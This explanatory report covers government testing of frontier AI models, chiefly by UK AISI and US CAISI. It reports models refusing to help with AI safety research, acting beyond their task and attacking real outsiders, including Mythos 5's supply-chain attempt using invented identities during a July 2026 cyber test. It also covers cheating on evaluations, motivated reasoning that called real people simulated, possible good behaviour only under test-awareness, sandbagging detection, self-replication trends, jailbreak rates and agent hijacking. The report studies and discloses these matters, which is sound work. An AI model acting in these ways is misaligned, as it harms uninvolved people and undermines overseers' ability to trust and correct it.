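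The o1 results also show how the terms of access can affect a finding. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they tested an early version of the model, which lacked some of the safety measures planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might still do better on many of the tests. So o1's score of 50% on software engineering, against 67% for the best comparison model, may understate the ability of the version released to customers.

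The US institute tested Sonnet's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It did worse than human experts at planning molecular cloning, understanding laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. When it could use software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model did about as well as the best comparison models. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

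The safeguard results for Sonnet were the most worrying. The British testers reused, unchanged, an attack they had developed against the previous Sonnet. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8% of the time on the first attempt, and with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. A simple prompt template raised its compliance with harmful tasks involving tools from 12.9% to 84.4%. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) concluded that the safeguards they tested would not reliably stop a determined attacker, which was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before it released the model.

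The testers acknowledged limits to their work. They did not declare either model safe or fit for release, in line with the British institute's founding terms. Users would probably find better ways to draw out Sonnet's abilities and get past its safeguards than the testers had in the time available. The institutes had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person, so a user willing to spend more might get better results. The British institute reported faults in its data from the Sonnet software tests, where it may have recorded some technical failures as failures by the model. More time would have helped with several of these problems. Deeper access would have helped with others, but it would not have made the biology questions, which measured ordinary research skills, a test of weapons knowledge.

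### Access in 2026

Outsiders often learn that a government has tested a model from its system card, the safety report that the developer publishes, but they may learn little else about the tests. In its card for o1, OpenAI mentioned the American and British tests and noted that they were "not included in this report".

In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues examined public evaluation reports by developers and outside testers. They found some improvement, with longer testing periods and more access to models' chains of thought. But the terms remained inconsistent, and testers typically had only days. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to design new tests, find out why a model failed and rerun the tests.

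*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, describes more limited access. Outside testers seldom got a model more than a few weeks before launch, and they rarely if ever saw its training data, internals, chains of thought or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained it. The finding on chains of thought is hard to reconcile with the cases that Charnock and colleagues cite. Both papers cover private testers as well as public ones, and governments may get better terms. NIST reported four months later that the American centre frequently had access to models without full safeguards, which suggests that governments sometimes do get better terms, though NIST mentioned neither retraining nor weights.

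Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the model. A minor update might need only black-box testing, while a model with a sudden jump in ability might call for white-box access and full documentation. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, would be a natural candidate for the deepest level. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. That timing suggests the testers had the model before the announcement, but doesn't show how deeply they could examine it.

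Good access to one model does not guarantee access to the next. Anthropic did not give the British institute its later Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The US government also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain, but had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

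## What has government testing found?

A government can test an open-weight model or a product already on sale without permission, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards switched off. Test results are more useful if they add to what the developer has reported, either by revealing a weakness it left out or by comparing the model fairly with its rivals.

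### Chinese open-weight models

On 30 September 2025 the US centre published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies.

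The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. In "agent hijacking", an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

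The centre's test of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, directly contradicted the developer. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement:

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
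| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

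V4 Pro was slightly behind on three well-known public tests and far behind on the two private ones. Training on public questions, which raises a model's score without making it more capable, may explain part of this difference but not all of it, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public collection.

The centre used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to turn many scores into a single lag. The method gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. The centre fitted these values to all the results, gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and put the models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.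 V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. A different set of benchmarks would have produced a different lag, but the centre committed to its set before it saw the results.

In July 2026 the centre tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also lists the developer's published results in each area next to the centre's. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had published no benchmark results for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to develop working exploits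 (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the user stated no harmful purpose.

CAISI has also tested two models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model of its time but still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, so users who tried it only in English could easily have missed the higher rate.

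In July 2026 the British and American bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. One used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and the British institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged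 28.5 steps.

### Were the Chinese evaluations about trade?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the 2025 DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". Both his words and the centre's instructions support the criticism that the centre was serving a trade rivalry. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Prices and download counts are useful to a trade official but are weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

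The measurements are harder to dismiss, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same models and repeat the public tests. Several later results also favoured Chinese models. In 2025 the centre found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of eight benchmarks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The rivalry between the US and China probably influenced which models the centre wrote about, and what ministers said about them, more than it influenced the scores.

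The centre could test open-weight Chinese models without their developers' permission, but it relied on American companies for some of the comparisons. It compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, all with their system-level safeguards disabled. Customers could not get those versions, and Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Without the companies' help, the centre could still have scored GLM-5.2, but it would have known less about how far ahead the American models were.

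### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

The British institute made its own comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. The gap in ability between them matters because a closed model's developer can monitor users, ban them and repair weak safeguards, whereas nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If open models trail closed ones by several months, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before similar abilities are available without those controls.

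AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a separate test, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. These comparisons produced the headline estimate that open models are 4 to 7 months behind. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

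The headline fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models. The institute tested the models on only a few networks. It also did not tune its software to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Cheaper models are a further concern for defenders, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

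Neither GLM-5.2 nor V4 Pro had matched the large gains that closed models made in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict when open models would. In a test published later the same month, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, had managed under the same limit. That lag of about five months, which is within AISI's range, gives a rough indication of when open models might catch up.

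### The persuasion experiments

The British institute has also studied whether chatbots can change people's minds. Its researchers ran experiments with universities, using models that were already public or that they could download and retrain. This work depended more on recruiting thousands of volunteers than on getting a company's permission.

The first large study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to each individual, which many people had feared would be how AI persuades, added less than one percentage point. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling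 it to persuade. Further training on successful persuasive conversations helped more than making the model larger, and could make a small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Tests that measure only opinions could be a poor guide to what a chatbot can get people to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, and collected 17,950 responses. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The fact-heavy approach, which was among the best at changing opinions, was the least effective of eight at getting signatures.

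In June 2026 the institute's researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

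AI moved opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

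The AI appears to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at recognising inaccurate claims.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The political effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

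Before these results, nobody knew whether AI could out-argue skilled and well-paid people. The results are weaker evidence about elections, because the participants were paid to hold conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would choose to have with a campaign's chatbot. In a separate British experiment, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet.

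### Two years of tests on closed models

At first, AISI did not publish most of its work on closed models. It mainly shared results within government and with AI companies, according to its post announcing its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report came out in December 2025 and drew on tests of more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. The companies gave the testers access to the models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version, but the testers often could not fine-tune them.

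In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of entry-level cyber tasks. By late 2025, the best completed half of them, and one model was the first to solve any expert-level tasks. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

In biology, the institute found that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group who had only the internet. The best models also scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Testers got around the misuse safeguards of every system they tried, although the strongest safeguards took far more expert effort to defeat than the weakest.

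The institute looked for early signs of abilities that could help a model escape human control. On simplified versions of the tasks a model would have to complete to copy itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The testers also searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for models reasoning about doing badly on purpose, and found no cases. The search covered only what the models had written down.

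The overview's charts of test results do not show which model or company got which score, so nobody can use them to find out whether a particular company had overstated the safety of its product. The trends were still new to the public, and only a body with access to several companies' models could have produced them. The institute planned to publish regular editions, but by late October 2026 its list of posts included no second one.

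The scores also depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in. After the institute's staff spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one model, its success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, governments wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about the model, according to *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The British institute had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model fairly with earlier ones.

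AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* largely supported the company's claims. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. When the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month later, it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

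The evaluation's simulated networks had no defenders, few protective tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which limited what anyone could conclude from the results. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones. This gave other companies a more useful guide to the danger than a general warning about the model's power would have.

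In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some high scores may include tasks that a model solved by a shortcut. In one cyber test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Did developers change anything?

The evidence that government tests led to changes in products comes mostly from the British government and is vague. In *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that helping developers find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards is a key part of its work. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the institute works "constructively with companies to strengthen" safeguards. Neither document links a specific finding to a specific fix. The institute attributes recent improvements to measures the companies introduced, such as new safety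 training at OpenAI and real-time monitoring at Anthropic, but does not say that its tests prompted those measures.

The institute has a reason to talk up its influence, and a company may prefer not to publicise a fault that a government found, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than the public record suggests. The effect is limited for open-weight models because the developer can improve its next model but cannot repair the copies people already have.

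Some findings were useful mainly to people outside the labs. After the Mythos Preview tests, the institute urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control access to their systems and keep proper logs, all of which they could do without waiting for Anthropic.

### Inspect

Inspect is the British institute's software for running evaluations. It handles the exchange between a model and its tools and scores the outcome, sometimes using a second model as the grader. The institute released Inspect as open source in April 2024, so anyone can use or change it. According to AISI's list of posts, the institute added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and tools for keeping AI agents inside an isolated environment in August 2025. Later additions help testers search long records of what a model did. In June 2026 the institute released parts of the wider research system behind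 its evaluations.

The US centre, CAISI, is one user of Inspect. CAISI reports that it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with an agent that comes with the software. To test GLM-5.2, it rebuilt a Carnegie Mellon University hacking test in Inspect and used an existing Inspect version of an OpenAI science test. Sharing the software saves governments from each building their own and makes it easier for them to reproduce one another's results.

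If a lab ended its agreement with the British institute, the institute would keep its Inspect software, its test questions and its staff's experience of using them, but it would still need a model to test. Other governments could also go on using the public parts. The most sensitive tests are not public because they could help someone misuse a model. Keeping them secret also stops developers from training their models on the questions.

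### Results by permission and new information

| Result | Did it need a company's permission? | What did it add to the developer's account? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (US, September 2025) | No | Security and censorship compared with American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (US, December 2025) | No | Differences in censorship between languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (US, May 2026) | No | A lag of about eight months, against about two on DeepSeek's figures |
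| GLM-5.2 (US, July 2026) | Not for GLM-5.2, but yes for American models without full safeguards | Results on cyber ability, hijacking and safeguards, where Z.ai had published none |
| Kimi K3 (UK and US, July 2026) | Not to use the public model, but yes for American models without full safeguards | An independent measure of its hacking ability |
| Open-weight cyber comparison (UK, July 2026) | Not for the open models | A lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
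| Persuasion experiments (UK, 2025 and 2026) | No | Effects on real people, compared with expert persuaders |
| Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (UK and US, late 2024) | Yes | Comparison with other companies' models |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK, December 2025) | Yes, for unreleased models and special versions | Trends across companies, but no scores for named models |
| Claude Mythos Preview (UK, April and May 2026) | Yes | Independent confirmation, comparison with rivals and clearer limits |

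## Has alignment research moved into government?

Most government tests measure what a model can do, or what somebody could do with it. Alignment research includes three jobs: testing models for misaligned behaviour, investigating why that behaviour occurs, and developing training methods that prevent it. Testing requires only a finished model. Researchers investigating causes usually need to read the model's written reasoning and, ideally, to know how the developer trained it. Those developing training methods have to train models.

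The British institute tests models for misalignment and has begun to investigate its causes, but it pays outside researchers to do much of the work on prevention. Canada's institute contributes to the British research fund. The US centre's evaluations of Chinese models came closest to alignment when they measured agent hijacking, which is whether an outsider can make a model act against its user. That measurement gives little evidence of what the model would do on its own.

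### Testing models for misaligned behaviour

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misaligned behaviour as "nascent". One difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

In one evaluation, the institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage by any of them. But two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 that the institute had before release, often refused to help with the research. Refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, but they would still delay a lab that relied on the model for this work.

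The institute also studies how to detect misalignment and what causes it. According to AISI's list of posts, in December 2025 it reported on ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance by a model. In April 2026 it described methods for studying how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's main contribution to new methods is the Alignment Project, an international grant fund launched in 2025 with £15 million. Greenberg reported in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that researchers could apply for up to £1 million each and for a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Private investors would offer venture capital to new companies in the field. The fund's advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

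By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to AISI. If all the money went to those projects, each would get £450,000 on average, enough to employ a few researchers for a few years. The grants support work on how to keep AI systems following ethical goals as they become more capable, and how to keep them transparent and answerable to human oversight. Academics can work on these problems with theory, small models or open-weight models.

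Two companies were among the founding contributors: Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. The others included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and two British public funding bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

Company money lets the fund support more research than the government would pay for alone, and the computing credits help academics run large experiments they could not otherwise afford. Researchers with grants from a public fund can also work on alignment without joining a lab. If Anthropic spent the same money on its own staff, fewer people outside the company would understand the subject.

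But a contributor can stop contributing, which gives the fund's managers a reason to keep it happy. Even without suppressing anything, they could favor projects that give the labs useful techniques over projects that might show that a technique doesn't work, or that a lab should delay a model until someone finds a better technique. How serious the risk is depends on each company's share of the money and on whether contributors help choose projects.

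The fund pays outside researchers, so companies that contribute to it are not paying the institute's testers. The institute also published its most critical work on an Anthropic model more than a year after announcing Anthropic's support. One case cannot rule out subtler influence on which grants are chosen, but it is good evidence that Anthropic had not bought the institute's silence. On balance, the company money has probably expanded the public effort, though the arrangement would be easier to trust if contributors did not help select projects.

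Cavanaugh and Camilleri have a different objection to the institute's role as a funder. They think its technical staff are its most critical asset and that it should avoid overstretching them by becoming a research funder. Britain already has public bodies whose main job is awarding grants, and two of them contribute to this fund. The institute can argue that it knows better than these bodies which alignment problems appear in the newest models, but it could advise them without running the fund.

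### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, models that UK AISI was testing acted against real people who had no part in the test. The institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts to solve challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those attempts, a model took action on the live internet that went beyond its task. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 attempts.

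In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target is expected to use. The model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented harm and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable model.

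The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no system for monitoring the evaluation while it ran. Such a system might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

Staff had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The models therefore did not break out of a secure environment. Staff had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because until then it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

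Some of the task instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the challenge seemed impossible to solve within the rules. Mythos 5 attempted to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The faulty instructions explain only part of this behavior, since models also went outside the task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

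The institute had already studied containment. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Both studies were about what a model could do while confined, but in July the institute had left internet access open.

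UK AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

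Private testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In those cases, a contractor's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed them five days before the British report. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also reported incidents. The institute was no worse at containment than much of the industry, but it should have been better because it advises others on testing dangerous models.

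### What the institute's investigation found

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the test's design would be mostly to blame. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it was.

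The researchers started from the record of the original run. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the testing software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited its summary. They first replaced words that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 statements that the maintainer, the person in charge of the targeted project, was real and unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

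Starting from each edited summary, the researchers either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task. They tested nine amounts of added evidence, with 25 continuations each, or 225 per model. A simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when working on the task, it went ahead with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but still went ahead in 3 of 25. They note that a model might treat this order as less binding because it appeared in a summary of past work rather than in the instructions,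 where a user would normally put it.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. The finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and little or none in the rest.

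The models often gave poor arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the model was released in June 2026.

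Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusion that would let it finish the task. Its invalid arguments all favoured carrying on, and it used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. When asked, the model said an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when left to work. That is not easily explained by the simpler possibility of habit, in which a model that has mostly been given artificial exercises assumes that every exercise is artificial.

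The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was false. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

### Was Mythos 5 an isolated case?

To find out how common such attacks were, the institute created 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. It ran eight models through the challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

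| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
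| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical difficulties, so it might go further where an attack was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model's long reasoning used up the available space in 153 of its 200 runs.

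UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the result in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In 89% of its runs, the model correctly wrote that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it might act differently if it believed the targets were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that testers take misconduct seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that real people were simulated. Such claims also make models harder to supervise. Anthropic had found that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

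The institute relied on Anthropic for much of this work. It could read the models' full chains of thought and run the models with cyber filters off, and a few researchers on each side had agreed terms for examining the unredacted records. The simulated challenges ran on the institute's version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic published in 2025, with Anthropic's Opus 5 simulating the outside world. Opus 5 also classified the results, including its own. A public body that wanted to judge the labs without their help would need another model, or many human readers, to classify the results.

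### Anthropic's analysis

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, 23 October. The two organisations had shared findings while they worked but used different methods. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic studied the supply-chain attack closely, then the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task, and found further attempts to get round security and spread harmful code. Anthropic considered the episode about as serious as an earlier incident of its own with the same model, but a slightly smaller departure from the task, because this time Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first.

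Both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that its successors behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but the institute could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had become better at noticing that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. The institute's researchers also read some of Opus 5.5's reasoning and thought that this awareness partly explained its good behaviour.

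Anthropic knows what it changed in training, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it also has an interest in believing that the changes worked. Both sides' published evidence better supports the institute's caution, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would produce the same low scores. Researchers could make progress by building scenarios that newer models do not recognise as tests, and the institute is working on more realistic simulations.

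After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its safety documentation for Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cyber tests, which included the British incident and others Anthropic had found in its own records.

The case is evidence that a public body can examine a frontier lab's model in depth and publish findings the lab would not have chosen to publish. It is also evidence that the institute failed to contain an experiment it had designed and needed a stranger's good judgement to stop the worst of it. A week after the discovery, the institute published an initial report that described its own errors and the model's conduct.

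### Investigations by METR

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does comparable work, testing frontier models and investigating incidents. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a brief independent investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the investigation among the evidence that attacks on real targets are not confined to one developer's models.

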